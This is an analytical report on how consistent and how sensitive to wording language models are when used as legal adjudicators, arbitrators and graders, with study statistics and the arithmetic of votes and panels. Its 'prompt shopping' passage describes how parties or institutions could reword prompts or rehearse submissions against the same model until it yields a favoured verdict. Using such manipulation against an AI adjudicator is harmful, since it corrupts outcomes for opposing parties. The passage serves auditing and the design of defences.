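In *United States v. Deleon* (2024), the trial court had increased a robber's sentence because he "physically restrained" a victim by pointing a gun at a cashier. Judge Newsom of the Eleventh Circuit Court of Appeals agreed that precedent required upholding the increase, but he thought the precedent was wrong. He knew of no reputable dictionary that defined the whole phrase, so he asked ChatGPT for its ordinary meaning and then asked Claude the same question. When he asked Claude a second time, the answer was shorter and organised differently, which he admits "rocked me back on my heels".

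Newsom then asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the question ten times each, in a new chat every time. The 30 answers differed in length and in their examples, but all of them tied restraint to bodily contact or to a physical object or barrier. This matched the definition his colleague Judge Rosenbaum had assembled from dictionaries. Newsom came to regard the small differences as a point in the models' favour. He reasoned that a survey of ordinary English speakers would not produce 30 identical sentences either, and that a court looking for ordinary meaning wants to find what the answers share.

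This argument is sensible for definitions, which can differ in wording and still mean the same thing, but it does not carry over to verdicts, because a ruling for the defendant and a ruling for the government cannot both stand. Newsom points out that he asked models what the phrase meant, whereas other researchers had asked them to apply such phrases to the facts and decide. A model could define restraint the same way every time and still give different answers on whether pointing a gun at someone qualifies. Each model was also run only ten times, and even if all ten answers agree, the chance of a different one could be as high as 26%.

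### Newer models on contract questions

No published study appears to have repeatedly given court cases to the models released in late 2026. The closest recent evidence is about contracts. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave ten systems a contract and a statement about it, such as a claim that one party may copy confidential information. Each system had to say whether the contract supports the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it.

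In their first experiment, Zhang and colleagues used 30 contracts with one question each. They sent each question in four formats, three times per format. Pairing answers to identical requests gives 360 pairs across the four formats for most models. The two answers differed in 6 pairs (1.7%) for Claude Sonnet 5, 10 (2.8%) for GPT-6-Astra and 25 (6.9%) for GPT-5.6-Terra. For two small Qwen models, they differed in between 10% and 11% of pairs.

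These percentages directly estimate how often a replay would fail to reproduce an accurately recorded answer. If an institution had accurately recorded 1,000 such answers from GPT-6-Astra, about 28 would come out differently on replay. An auditor who treated every mismatch as a sign of tampering would raise a false alarm for each.

Zhang and colleagues later sent each of the 30 questions 12 times, in one format, to four of the systems. Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the same answer all 12 times on all 30 questions, Sonnet 5 on 29, and Terra on 24. On five questions, Gemini's repeated answer was wrong. With only 30 questions, the estimates are rough. Terra's answers varied on six questions, which is compatible with a true rate of unstable questions anywhere from 8% to 39%.

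The contract questions were also easier to answer consistently than a lawsuit would be, because the answer depends on a single document and nobody argues the other side. The low rates for Sonnet 5 and GPT-6-Astra are encouraging, but only a repeat of the split-appeals experiment would show whether newer models are steadier on hard cases.

Some systems list the legal issues before proposing an outcome, as the American Arbitration Association's does, and that list can also change between runs. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) describes two runs of a model that extracted the issues from 50 court judgments. Its output could vary even at temperature zero with a fixed seed. The runs had 63 issues in common, and roughly a fifth of the issues on either list had no match on the other. Extracting issues from the parties' submissions may well be harder, because in a finished judgment the court has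 already set out what was in dispute. An issue missing from the list might never reach the verdict stage.

### Repeat tests of AI graders

Researchers have done much more repeat testing on grading, in which one language model judges text that other models wrote. Grading is similar in form to a court case, since the grader often has to choose between two competing answers.

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small, older OpenAI models choose the better of two answers on 29 tasks, 50 times per task at temperature 1. The flip rate, meaning the share of runs that departed from the most common verdict, averaged 13.6%. The median task had a flip rate of 4% for one model and 6% for the other, but eight of the 29 tasks exceeded 20% for each model. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of answers of similar quality, so these results have the same selection effect as the split appeals.

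Yagubyan shuffled the order in which the two answers appeared, and one of the models significantly favored the first, so some of the flips may come from the order rather than chance. The same problem affects his results at temperature zero, where the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for one model and 7.9% for the other.

Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, tested four newer graders at temperature zero through Google's cloud service, running each item ten times. On one set of 500 prompts, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13% of its verdicts and Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 4.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5% and 10% across the tests. Gemini changed about 40% of its verdicts on the items where it changed any, which implies that roughly one item in eight accounted for all its changes.

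Other graders show a similar range. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 graded 774 items eight times each and gave the same verdict every time on 91.1% of them. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), GPT-5.6-Luna graded 82 items twice and gave the same verdict both times on 71. The same paper includes results for Jev, a system that gives a probability with each verdict. Over five passes, Jev's verdict changed only on items where that probability averaged between 0.4 and 0.6. An auditor could use such probabilities to choose which cases to repeat.

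Ayyagari's results are fairly reassuring for audits that count outcomes across many cases. He used the graders to compare ten models, two of which were also graders, with a fixed opponent. Over ten complete runs, Gemini's individual verdicts changed, but no model went from winning overall to losing or the reverse. Random changes should likewise tend to cancel out in the rate at which tenants win across a docket. In Ayyagari's runs, they cancelled out less well for the two Claude Sonnet graders, whose rankings had a different top three or top five in about half of the comparisons between runs.

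## How wording changes verdicts

An auditor can measure how much a verdict varies by chance by submitting the same case repeatedly, word for word. But two lawyers would describe the same dispute differently, and an arbitration body could phrase its instructions to the model in dozens of ways. Prompt sensitivity is how much the verdict changes, beyond this chance variation, when the case or instructions are reworded in ways that should make no legal difference.

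### Which changes ought to matter

Deciding what "should make no legal difference" takes some legal judgement. Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, use a story based on an American case, *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* John, a contractor, has insurance for claims that arise from his "landscaping" work. He installs an in-ground trampoline for a family, their daughter later hurts herself on it, and the family successfully sues him. John then claims on his policy. A tester could change this case in several ways:

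| Change | Example | Should the verdict change? |
|---|---|---|
| Form | The question asks for "no or yes" in place of "yes or no" | No |
| Paraphrase | John "put in" the trampoline in place of "installed" it | No |
| Tone | John's statement is angry or frightened | Rarely |
| Advocacy | John's lawyer argues that digging up and levelling a garden is landscaping | Sometimes |
| Material fact | The trampoline stood on the lawn and John dug nothing | Quite possibly |

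An adjudicator is defective if its ruling changes when the same question is formatted or paraphrased differently. Putting "no" before "yes" in the question, for example, cannot justify a ruling against John. Testers need to paraphrase carefully, though, because many legal disputes are about words. They can retell the story of the trampoline freely, but they cannot replace "landscaping" with "garden work", because John and his insurer disagree about the word "landscaping".

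Tone is usually irrelevant too, but it can be evidence, as when a tenant's panic about her child's breathing suggests how bad the damp is. The quality of a party's argument is harder to classify as relevant or irrelevant, because legal systems give parties a hearing so that they can change the decision-maker's mind. Material facts must be able to change the verdict, because deciding a case means responding to them.

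### The dispute over ordinary meaning

Much of the research on wording in law concerns one narrow task, finding the ordinary meaning of a legal text. American judges often read a statute or contract as an ordinary speaker of English would, and some scholars and judges have suggested asking a language model for that reading.

The law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman made an early case for this in *Generative Interpretation* (2023). In one of their examples, the insurer Allied Mutual refused to pay a fertilizer firm, C&J, under its burglary policy because the burglars had left tyre marks but no visible tool marks. Arbel and Hoffman warn that a judge who relies only on his own reading of such a policy will tend to overestimate how many people share it, which psychologists call false consensus bias.

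The argument for models, as Purushothama and colleagues describe it, is that a model need only be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfectly accurate. Wording matters here because a lawyer who can get either answer by rephrasing the question can easily misuse the method. Arbel and Hoffman used 20 machine-written paraphrases of each scenario. Even if all 20 produced the same answer, up to 14% of possible wordings could plausibly produce the other one, by the same calculation that applies to 20 repeated runs.

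In *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), Jonathan Choi, also a law professor, tested the same five scenarios with 2,000 paraphrases each. Claude 3.5 wrote the paraphrases, and Choi measured how the relative probability of the two answers changed from one paraphrase to another. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that the results were considerably sensitive to wording across different models, training methods and ways of processing the output.

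*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reported dispersion, meaning how widely the results spread, but not how often the verdict flips. If the probability of "covered" ranges from 0.70 to 0.95 across wordings, the spread is wide, but "covered" is always the likelier answer. A range of 0.48 to 0.52 is much narrower, yet the likelier answer changes with the wording. The objection is strong for software that always picks the likeliest word, but weaker for the many current models that draw words at random according to their probabilities. With those models, the policyholder's chance of winning in the first example varies from 70% to 95% depending on the wording.

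Purushothama and colleagues point out that Choi's machine-written paraphrases sometimes changed the wording substantially, so part of the change in verdicts may have been a reasonable response to a slightly different case.

Brandon Waldon and colleagues took two questions that Judge Newsom had put to chatbots, about the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell* and of "physically restrained" in *Deleon*, and made small edits that were designed to produce the opposite conclusion and did. Because they searched for wordings that would have this effect, their results don't show how often an honest user would use one by accident.

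*Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, 2026) separates two complaints that the other critics tend to conflate. The reliability gap is that models do not always give consistent, reproducible answers. The epistemic gap is that even a consistent answer might not measure what ordinary people understand by a word. The paper argues that neither the amount of text a model was trained on nor the persuasiveness of its output closes the epistemic gap.

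### Nine ways of asking about one claim

Purushothama, Waldon and colleagues ran a much larger controlled test. They took 138 short insurance disputes, which Waldon and other researchers had already put to more than 1,300 Americans, and changed only the final question. Two forms asked whether the insurance covered the policyholder, one with "yes or no" and the other with "no or yes". Another asked whether he was *not* covered. Four asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement that he was covered, or with one that he was not. The last two offered the answers as options A and B, one in each order.

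They gave all nine forms to 15 models, ranging from the old GPT-2 through various sizes of Llama to GPT-4. They recorded the probability each model assigned to "yes", "no" or an option letter as the first word of its answer, so no model could reason before deciding.

This produced 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. In only 9 of them did the model reach the same verdict under all nine forms, and 5 of those 9 belonged to GPT-4. The forms differed greatly in how often they produced a verdict at odds with the one that the same model gave under most of the nine:

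| Question form | Verdicts against the model's majority | Share of 2,070 |
|---|---|---|
| Is he covered, yes or no? | 188 | 9% |
| Is he covered, no or yes? | 275 | 13% |
| Is he not covered? | 489 | 24% |
| Option A "not covered", option B "covered" | 493 | 24% |
| Do you agree that he is covered? | 501 | 24% |
| Option A "covered", option B "not covered" | 809 | 39% |
| Do you disagree that he is not covered? | 918 | 44% |
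| Do you agree that he is not covered? | 1,045 | 50% |
| Do you disagree that he is covered? | 1,256 | 61% |

Much of the inconsistency therefore comes from negation and from the word "disagree". Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that a question like "Do you disagree that he is not covered?" also confuses people. Nobody tested the nine forms on the human respondents, so the human rate of inconsistency is unknown. A court that writes its own instructions can avoid such questions.

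Negation explains only part of the problem. Swapping the two options, which should make no legal difference, raised the share of odd verdicts from 24% to 39%. When Purushothama and colleagues set aside the four forms that caused most of the problems, the verdicts under the remaining five still matched on only 33% of items.

Some models' verdicts barely depended on the dispute, and Purushothama and colleagues compare such models to a stopped clock. On the plain yes-or-no question, six of the 15 models gave the same verdict on at least 127 of the 138 disputes. Of those six, two small Llama models found the policyholder covered in all 138, and a somewhat larger one found the policyholder covered in none.

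An adjudicator that gave the same verdict in every case would pass any test that reruns a case or changes a party's race. Auditors therefore have to confirm that material facts affect an adjudicator's verdicts before counting consistency in its favor.

Models of this kind also inflate the headline result. A model that answers "yes" to everything will find John covered when asked whether he is covered, and not covered when asked whether he is not covered. Its verdicts can never be unanimous across the nine forms, but this inconsistency comes from a failure to process the question, so it is poor evidence about how a competent model would behave.

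GPT-4, the most developed model in the group, was much steadier than the other 14. Its verdict differed from its own majority verdict in 18% of answers, compared with an average of 33% for the others, and at least seven of the nine forms of the question produced the same verdict in 125 of the 138 disputes. GPT-4 also came closest to the human respondents. Its probabilities on the plain question predicted the majority human view 83% of the time, using the best possible cut-off between the two verdicts. Always answering "covered" would have been right 61% of the time.

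GPT-4 was sometimes confident when it was wrong. In one dispute, a sculptor fills her bathtub with paint, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. Her policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 overwhelmingly favored "covered", but only 17% of the people agreed.

Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose mostly older and lightly trained models to test Judge Newsom's suggestion in *Snell* that reading enormous amounts of text is enough to make a model a good guide to ordinary usage. Their results are strong evidence against that idea, but much weaker evidence about the systems that courts and arbitration bodies are buying in 2026, which have had far more training and usually reason at length before they answer.

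### What newer models do

The closest thing to a repeat on a newer model is a 2026 test by Dawson Petersen and two of the same researchers, who tried GPT-5 on similar insurance disputes with fewer question forms and new human answers. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-5 with reasoning on was relatively robust to changes in wording, but that its answers still correlated poorly with people's. GPT-5 had therefore narrowed what Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein call the reliability gap, but not what they call the epistemic gap.

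Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, also found that rewording rarely changed verdicts outside law. He wrote two equivalent versions of each of ten moral dilemmas and gave them to five recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, first with reasoning off or at its minimum and then with more reasoning. In each mode, each model gave the same verdict on both versions of nine or ten of the dilemmas, and 94 of 100 comparisons matched across all models and modes.

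Ten pairs is such a small test that a model that matched on all of them could still plausibly change its verdict on a quarter of similar pairs. The dilemmas may also have been easy, since all five models agreed on 79 of the 100 scenarios in Madur's full set. If wording acts as chance does in the split appeals, it will matter most in contested cases, and a set of paraphrases drawn mainly from settled cases will miss its effect. More reasoning did not help here either. When Madur switched it on, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.1 each went from ten matches to nine.

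*Too Fast, Too Shallow* (2026) tested 19 models, including some reasoning models, on constitutional reasoning problems and found that logically irrelevant features of the problems heavily influenced the answers. Fewer than 70% of 196,000 answers were correct, and some mid-sized non-reasoning models beat the downloadable reasoning models.

Logic puzzles help show which kinds of rewording still cause trouble, because they have a provably correct answer. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), shuffling the order of the premises changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 percentage points. Completely rewriting the premises lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. On this evidence, a newer model may handle reordering well but paraphrase much less well, and paraphrase is what an adjudicator faces when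 two lawyers tell the same story.

Average accuracy can hide changes in individual answers. When the researchers added irrelevant information to the puzzles in the same tests, 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers went from right to wrong and 14.6% went from wrong to right. Nearly three in ten answers changed, but overall accuracy hardly moved, so a vendor that reported only accuracy would have seen no problem.

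Negation also remains difficult for some 2026 models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) tested 29 models on whether one statement followed from another. Average accuracy was between 67.6% and 71.4% on five affirmative versions of the question, but between 29.2% and 58.4% on negated versions. Accuracy was lowest for "does it not follow", where Claude Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each dropped by 60 points or more. That wording is arguably ambiguous, because a lawyer who asks "Does it not follow that he is liable?" is suggesting that it does follow. A model that read the question this way would be marked wrong even though its reading was a fair one.

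### Separating wording from chance

A verdict that changes after rewording might have changed even with the same wording. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) therefore give each item to a model four times, twice with one instruction and twice with a paraphrase of it. They measure the effect of rewording as the difference between how often the model agrees with itself when the wording stays the same and how often it agrees across the two wordings.

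Their models graded texts instead of deciding cases. One task, for example, asked whether a statement was "factually correct" in one version and whether it was "accurate" in the other. Across 25 models and 880 items, rewording cost this much agreement on average:

| Task | Agreement lost to rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Judging whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
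| Choosing the better of two responses | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

A verdict for one of two parties is more like the three lower rows than the top one. Much of the loss on coherence came from the five-point scale, which gives a rating more ways to change. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to "high" and "low", the loss fell to 7.4 points. An adjudicator that sets damages or apportions fault may therefore be more sensitive to wording than one that only names a winner.

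Losses varied widely between models. On the two-way tasks, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost between 1.2 and 1.9 points, while Llama 4 Scout lost between 7 and 13. Within one family of Qwen models, size did not predict the loss. The benchmark included no OpenAI models. Bellibatlu and colleagues considered 2 points the smallest important effect. When the analysis accounted for models from the same company tending to share weaknesses, only the results for coherence and truth clearly exceeded that threshold.

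These numbers look small partly because of how the measure works. Suppose a tenant wins with probability p under one wording and q under another. Two runs of the same wording agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², or q² + (1 − q)² for the second wording. One run of each wording agrees with probability pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). Subtracting this from the average of the other two leaves

(p − q)²

If rewording cuts the tenant's chance of winning from 90% to 70%, agreement falls only from 70% to 66%. A 4-point loss could therefore mean that 4 cases in 100 flip outright and the rest are unaffected, or that every party's chances shift by 20 points. Outright flips are more likely if a model nearly always gives the same verdict when rerun on the same wording, as many did in this study. For a less consistent model, an auditor would need many runs of each wording to tell which had happened.

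Noise can also hide sensitivity to wording. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 directly and then through an agent harness, which sent it the items in batches of fifty. On the coherence task, the measured drop in agreement from rewording shrank from 20.6 points to 12.4. This happened because the model's agreement with itself on identical text had fallen from 99.8% to 68.4%, which left less agreement for rewording to reduce. A vendor could therefore honestly report low sensitivity to wording for an erratic system. An auditor should ask for both the sensitivity to wording and the self-agreement on identical text, measured in the harness that the court will use.

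Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found faults, including that the correct answer always came first in the two-way tasks. Nobody has independently confirmed that the paired instructions in the current version call for the same judgement.

JudgeSense and the nine insurance questions both vary the instruction but not the case, which further limits their usefulness to a court. An institution can manage sensitivity to the instruction by choosing one version, publishing it and using it for everybody. It has no such control over how the parties describe their dispute, and there is less research on the effects of that wording.

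### Tone and the quality of argument

People without lawyers write differently from people who have them. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions from expert language into two lay versions, one calm and one distressed, and kept the original instructions and scoring. Of three leading models, at least one was almost unaffected by the rewording, while another got steadily worse as the language moved further from a lawyer's. The distressed version occasionally got a better answer because it emphasized the point that mattered.

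If a model handles plain English worse than legal prose, the harm would fall mainly on people who cannot afford a lawyer, and an auditor would have trouble seeing it in the records. Unrepresented tenants may lose more often because their cases are weaker, because they missed arguments a lawyer would have made, or because the model handled their plain English badly. To isolate the last cause, an auditor could rewrite a sample of their submissions the way a lawyer would write them, without adding facts or arguments, and compare the verdicts.

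It is less clear whether an adjudicator should respond to better arguments. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) measured how much models respond to them. They took 15 appeals on which the judges had split, five each from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. Four models acted as advocates and wrote arguments for both sides of every case, and 20 models or model configurations acted as judges. Each judge saw the facts and one argument per side, written by two different advocates randomly assigned to the sides.

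The stronger advocate in a pair typically won between 58% and 71% of the time, depending on the judge. If the arguments made no difference, it would have won about half the time. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. The large commercial models were among the less persuadable judges. The stronger advocate won about 60% of the time with GPT-5.1 at medium reasoning effort as the judge, compared with close to 70% with DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

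Suttle and Lillis don't treat this as a simple defect. The right to a hearing is pointless if the judge's mind cannot change, and experienced judges had disagreed on these cases, so a good argument might reasonably change the verdict. But they also think that a judge who sides with whichever advocate is more skilful has stopped exercising judgement. It would help to know whether the better advocates won because they made better points or because they wrote better prose.

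In half of their material, the advocate models saw only the facts and the legal question. In the other half, they also saw a summary of the real lawyers' arguments. If strong advocates won by spotting points that weak ones missed, giving everyone the lawyers' points should have narrowed the gap. But for the six configurations of large commercial models, the stronger advocate's average advantage over an even split was about 11 percentage points in both conditions. This suggests that presentation mattered a good deal. It is not conclusive, because a stronger model may also develop the same point with better legal reasoning, which a judge ought to credit.

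A low persuadability score isn't necessarily a good sign either. GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, one of the smallest systems in the study, was the judge least affected by the contest between the strongest and weakest advocates. Suttle and Lillis note that a judge can look independent when it is deciding at random or by the order of the arguments, and their further tests suggest that some models failed to tell strong arguments from weak ones.

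An auditor therefore has to hold advocacy constant, or at least record it. Two landlords with the same facts but different lawyers may properly get different verdicts, and the auditor can't tell from the verdicts alone whether the difference came from the advocacy or from irrelevant phrasing.

### Prompt shopping

Sensitivity to wording also gives people a way to cheat. Purushothama and colleagues warn of "prompt shopping", in which someone with a stake in the outcome rewords the prompt until the model gives the answer they want. A judge could do this with a question about ordinary meaning and cite only the last attempt. An arbitration body could try several instructions and keep the one that pleases its regular customers. Both can reassure outsiders by fixing the wording before seeing any results, or by disclosing every version they tried.

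A party can also shop for a favorable verdict by testing drafts of its submission on the same model. If one wording in ten would win a case, a party that tries 20 has an 88% chance of finding at least one that wins. It can submit that wording and keep the advantage at the real hearing, whereas it can't carry over a win that came from a lucky random draw. The party would need repeated runs to tell the two apart, but at $2.40 a run, testing 20 drafts 20 times each costs only $960.

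Lawyers have always chosen their words with the judge in mind, but they have never been able to rehearse before an exact copy of the judge. The American Arbitration Association's Resolution Simulator already makes this partly possible. The AI Arbitrator summarises a case before analysing it, which might reduce the effect of carefully chosen phrasing but might also replace it with wording that happens to favour one party.

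### Which text stands for the case

Wording effects do not prevent an auditor from replaying a decision, because the auditor reruns the stored text. But they make it harder to interpret a check on whether an institution applied one rule to everybody. If two tenants have the same facts, one may win and the other lose because their statements used different words, even though the model, instructions and settings were identical. The institution still applied one rule to both tenants, but it applied that rule to the text of their statements.

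Wording effects hamper the counterfactual test most, because every change to the facts also changes the wording. Each text t that describes the case has its own verdict probability pₜ, and the file the court happened to receive is only one such text.

An auditor could instead estimate the average of pₜ over many wordings, but that average depends on which wordings are included. Thousands of machine-written paraphrases and nine hand-made question forms would probably give different averages for the same dispute, and neither set represents the dispute better than the other. The auditor should therefore fix the set of wordings in advance, because auditors too can choose wordings that produce the result they want.

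Extra runs of the original file are no substitute for extra wordings. If an auditor samples m wordings at random and runs each one n times, the standard error of the estimated average is

√(B/m + W/(mn))

where B is the variance of pₜ between wordings and W is the average variance between runs of one wording. Suppose a tenant wins 60% of the time on average, and that this chance varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 20 points. Then B is 0.04 and W is 0.20. A thousand runs of a single wording leave a standard error of 20 points, almost all of it from the choice of wording. The same thousand runs spread over 50 wordings bring it down to about 3 points.

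The computing cost is the same either way, but someone with legal training has to confirm that each of the 50 versions still describes the same case. For a file of several hundred pages, this checking could easily cost more than all the runs.

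## Voting, panels and fixed classifiers as ways to steady the verdict

To limit the effects of chance and wording, an institution can run each case several times and issue the most common verdict. It can also put the case to several models, or have a simpler program with no randomness choose the winner. Each method can make verdicts more repeatable, but the evidence that it makes them more correct is much weaker.

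### The arithmetic of a majority vote

Suppose a party has verdict probability p and the institution runs the case n times, where n is odd and each run uses a fresh random draw. The party wins the vote if it wins more than half the runs, which happens with probability

Q = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The favoured party's chances are then:

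| Verdict probability | 3 votes | 11 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.80 | 90% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 0.70 | 78% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 75% | 98% |
| 0.51 | 51% | 53% | 58% |

A majority vote of 11 runs almost removes chance from the verdict when each run has a 0.90 probability of reaching the more likely outcome, but does very little when that probability is 0.51. An auditor who repeated the whole vote would get the same verdict more than 99.9% of the time at 0.90, compared with 82% for single runs, but only 63% of the time at 0.60, compared with 52%. At $2.40 a run, 11 votes on a long file cost about $26.

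With enough votes, even a very close case comes out the same way nearly every time. If a model reaches one verdict in 51% of runs, a majority vote over about 13,500 runs will return that verdict 99% of the time. Someone reading the decision could not tell that the losing party had a 49% chance of winning any single run. The institution can show how close the case was by publishing the tally, but a small tally gives only a rough estimate. A 7–4 vote is compatible with a verdict probability anywhere from 31% to 89%, and even an 11–0 vote is compatible with a 24% chance of the other verdict.

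The institution also has to fix the number of votes in advance and count all of them. In an evenly balanced case, an operator who could stop as soon as its preferred party was ahead would get that verdict within 11 runs 77% of the time. The votes must also be able to differ. At temperature zero on a server with batch-invariant software, all 11 runs give the same verdict, so the extra runs add nothing to the first.

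Voting can also produce a verdict that conflicts with the majority's findings on the issues. Suppose a tenant wins only if her flat was damp and the landlord knew. Of 11 runs, four find both facts, four find damp but no knowledge, and three find knowledge but no damp. The landlord wins the vote on the outcome by 7 to 4. Yet the runs find damp by 8 to 3 and knowledge by 7 to 4, so a vote on each issue would give the case to the tenant. Legal scholars call this the doctrinal paradox, and it also arises on courts with several judges. An institution whose software lists the issues before proposing an outcome needs to say beforehand whether it will count votes on the outcome or on each issue.

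### Voting over paraphrases

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of the same file does not remove the effect of its wording, and can enlarge it. Suppose the tenant would win 80% of runs under one description of her case and 40% under another with the same meaning. With a majority vote of 11 runs, she would win 99% of the time under the first description and 25% under the second, so the gap would grow from 40 points to 74.

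The institution could instead give each run a different paraphrase. If half the possible paraphrases behave like the first description and half like the second, each vote has a 60% chance of going to the tenant. She then wins a majority 75% of the time, whichever description she filed. This should also make prompt shopping less effective, because the model would rarely receive the exact wording that a party had tested. But a party could fairly object to losing on sentences it did not write.

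Choi's experiment with 2,000 paraphrases per scenario gives some idea of how much voting would help. Arbel and Hoffman, in *Generative Gap Filling*, use his figures to calculate how often rewording flipped GPT-4.1's verdict. In two of the five scenarios, at most 3% of paraphrases flipped it, and in another, between 2% and 9% did. A vote over 11 paraphrases would almost always return the more common verdict in those three scenarios. In one of the other two, between 31% and 47% of paraphrases flipped the verdict, so the same vote would return the more common one only 58% to 91% of the time.

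### Panels of different models

Repeated runs and paraphrases cannot correct a bias that the model has in every run. A panel of different models might, if their biases cancel out. Federico Ast and two colleagues argue for such panels in Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*. All three hold positions at Kleros, a company that resolves disputes with panels of crowdsourced jurors, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

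Ast and his colleagues gave two models 99 customer disputes from a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, with the same decision rules given to human jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in 3 cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14, which was closer to the jurors' result. They suggest a tribunal of several models, perhaps dozens, and ask whether the law of large numbers could replace the procedures for challenging a biased arbitrator.

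The law of large numbers would help only if the models made largely independent mistakes. Arbel and Hoffman's experiments are a good test of this because they used legal questions with known answers. They took real contracts, hid a term the parties had negotiated, described a dispute the term would settle, and asked readers to choose among four possible outcomes. In a rapper's contract with a booking agency, for example, the hidden clause entitled the agency to its commission even if the show never took place, unless the agency had been grossly negligent.

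Asked to choose the missing term in three contracts, 465 lay readers were right 55% of the time, and 48 lawyers and judges 59%. Six language models, run 20 times each, were right 88% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 25%. This is strong evidence that models can infer a missing term from the rest of a contract, but weaker evidence about litigation. Arbel and Hoffman suspect that most live contract disputes involve terms the parties disagreed on or did not want a court to supply, and the experiment provides little evidence about those.

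They then gave the six models 119 commercial contracts, nearly all filed in 2025 or 2026, and ran each model once per contract. Accuracy averaged 87%, and every model scored between 84% and 92%. All six were right on 87 contracts, and all six were wrong on five. If the models had erred independently with the same accuracy, all six would have been right on about 53 contracts, and the chance of all six being wrong on even one would have been about 1 in 2,000.

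The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.54, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When n equally accurate models have errors with correlation ρ, they reduce the variance of the average error as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent models would. For these six, that comes to 1.6. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.9, so dozens more models with the same correlation would add very little.

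Correlated errors also make agreement between models weaker evidence that an answer is correct. If two models are each right 87% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and their errors are independent, an answer they agree on is right 98% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.54, it is right 91% of the time, only slightly better than one model alone.

Agreement among all six models was still informative, since they were right on 87 of the 89 contracts where they chose the same answer. A model-assisted review classified all five of the terms that every model got wrong as reversals of a usual market or legal rule. One let a licensee pass its rights to anyone without the licensor's consent. Across the 119 contracts, the models recovered 94% of the terms that followed the usual rule and 60% of those that departed from it. Parties with unusual terms therefore face the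 greatest risk that a confident panel will be wrong.

Arbel and Hoffman also tried a strict-majority panel, which needs more than half its members to agree. It gave no answer on eight contracts. On each of the five contracts that every model got wrong, at least four models chose the same wrong answer, so the panel would have returned it. Arbel and Hoffman conclude that a panel offers "contestability and replication" but not independent verification.

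*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that, when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the vote could not identify which one. A court that had tested the models beforehand would have got more correct answers by using the best one alone.

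*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer, and models of similar size, were more likely to make the same mistakes, so choosing panel members from different companies should help. The study also found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so a panel of more accurate models may make fewer mistakes but be less able to catch those that remain.

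### Acting only when different routes agree

An institution can also let the software decide only when several answers match. Chejarla (2026) tested a simple version of this in *Anchor and Check*. The main model first answers once at temperature zero, and this answer is called the anchor. The same model then answers under a different prompt, for example with the multiple-choice options in reverse order, and a model from another family answers as well. If all three answers match, the system acts on the anchor. Otherwise, it refers the question to a person.

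Chejarla tested eight downloadable models on 6,000 questions in mathematics, science and general knowledge. None of the questions was a legal case. The anchor was wrong 23.6% of the time. Under the strict rule, the system acted on 70.1% of the items, and 5.4% of those answers were wrong. For every 1,000 questions, this means:

| | Anchor right | Anchor wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System acts | 663 | 38 | 701 |
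| Person decides | 101 | 198 | 299 |

The rule therefore caught 84% of the errors and acted on the other 16%. Those 38 wrong answers had passed every check, so nothing in the record would distinguish them from the 663 correct ones.

The source of the extra answers mattered more than their number. When the anchor was wrong, a second run of the same model at temperature 0.8 gave the same wrong answer 41% to 77% of the time, depending on the subject. The alternate prompt produced it 27% to 55% of the time, and the model from another family 19% to 44%. When five runs of one model all agreed, they were wrong 7.9% of the time, compared with 5.4% when the three answers obtained in different ways agreed. An institution that has money for a few extra runs would probably do better to spend it on different prompts and models.

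A bare majority was poor evidence. On 14.5% of the items, only one of the two checks supported the anchor, and the anchor was wrong in 45% of those cases. A court that accepted two votes out of three would have acted on the anchor in all of these split cases.

The comparison step is deterministic, so an auditor can apply the rule to the three stored answers and confirm that it gives the recorded action. Generating the answers again may produce different ones. When Chejarla repeated the calls, the anchor changed on 7.7% of items, and the choice between acting and referring changed on 5.2%.

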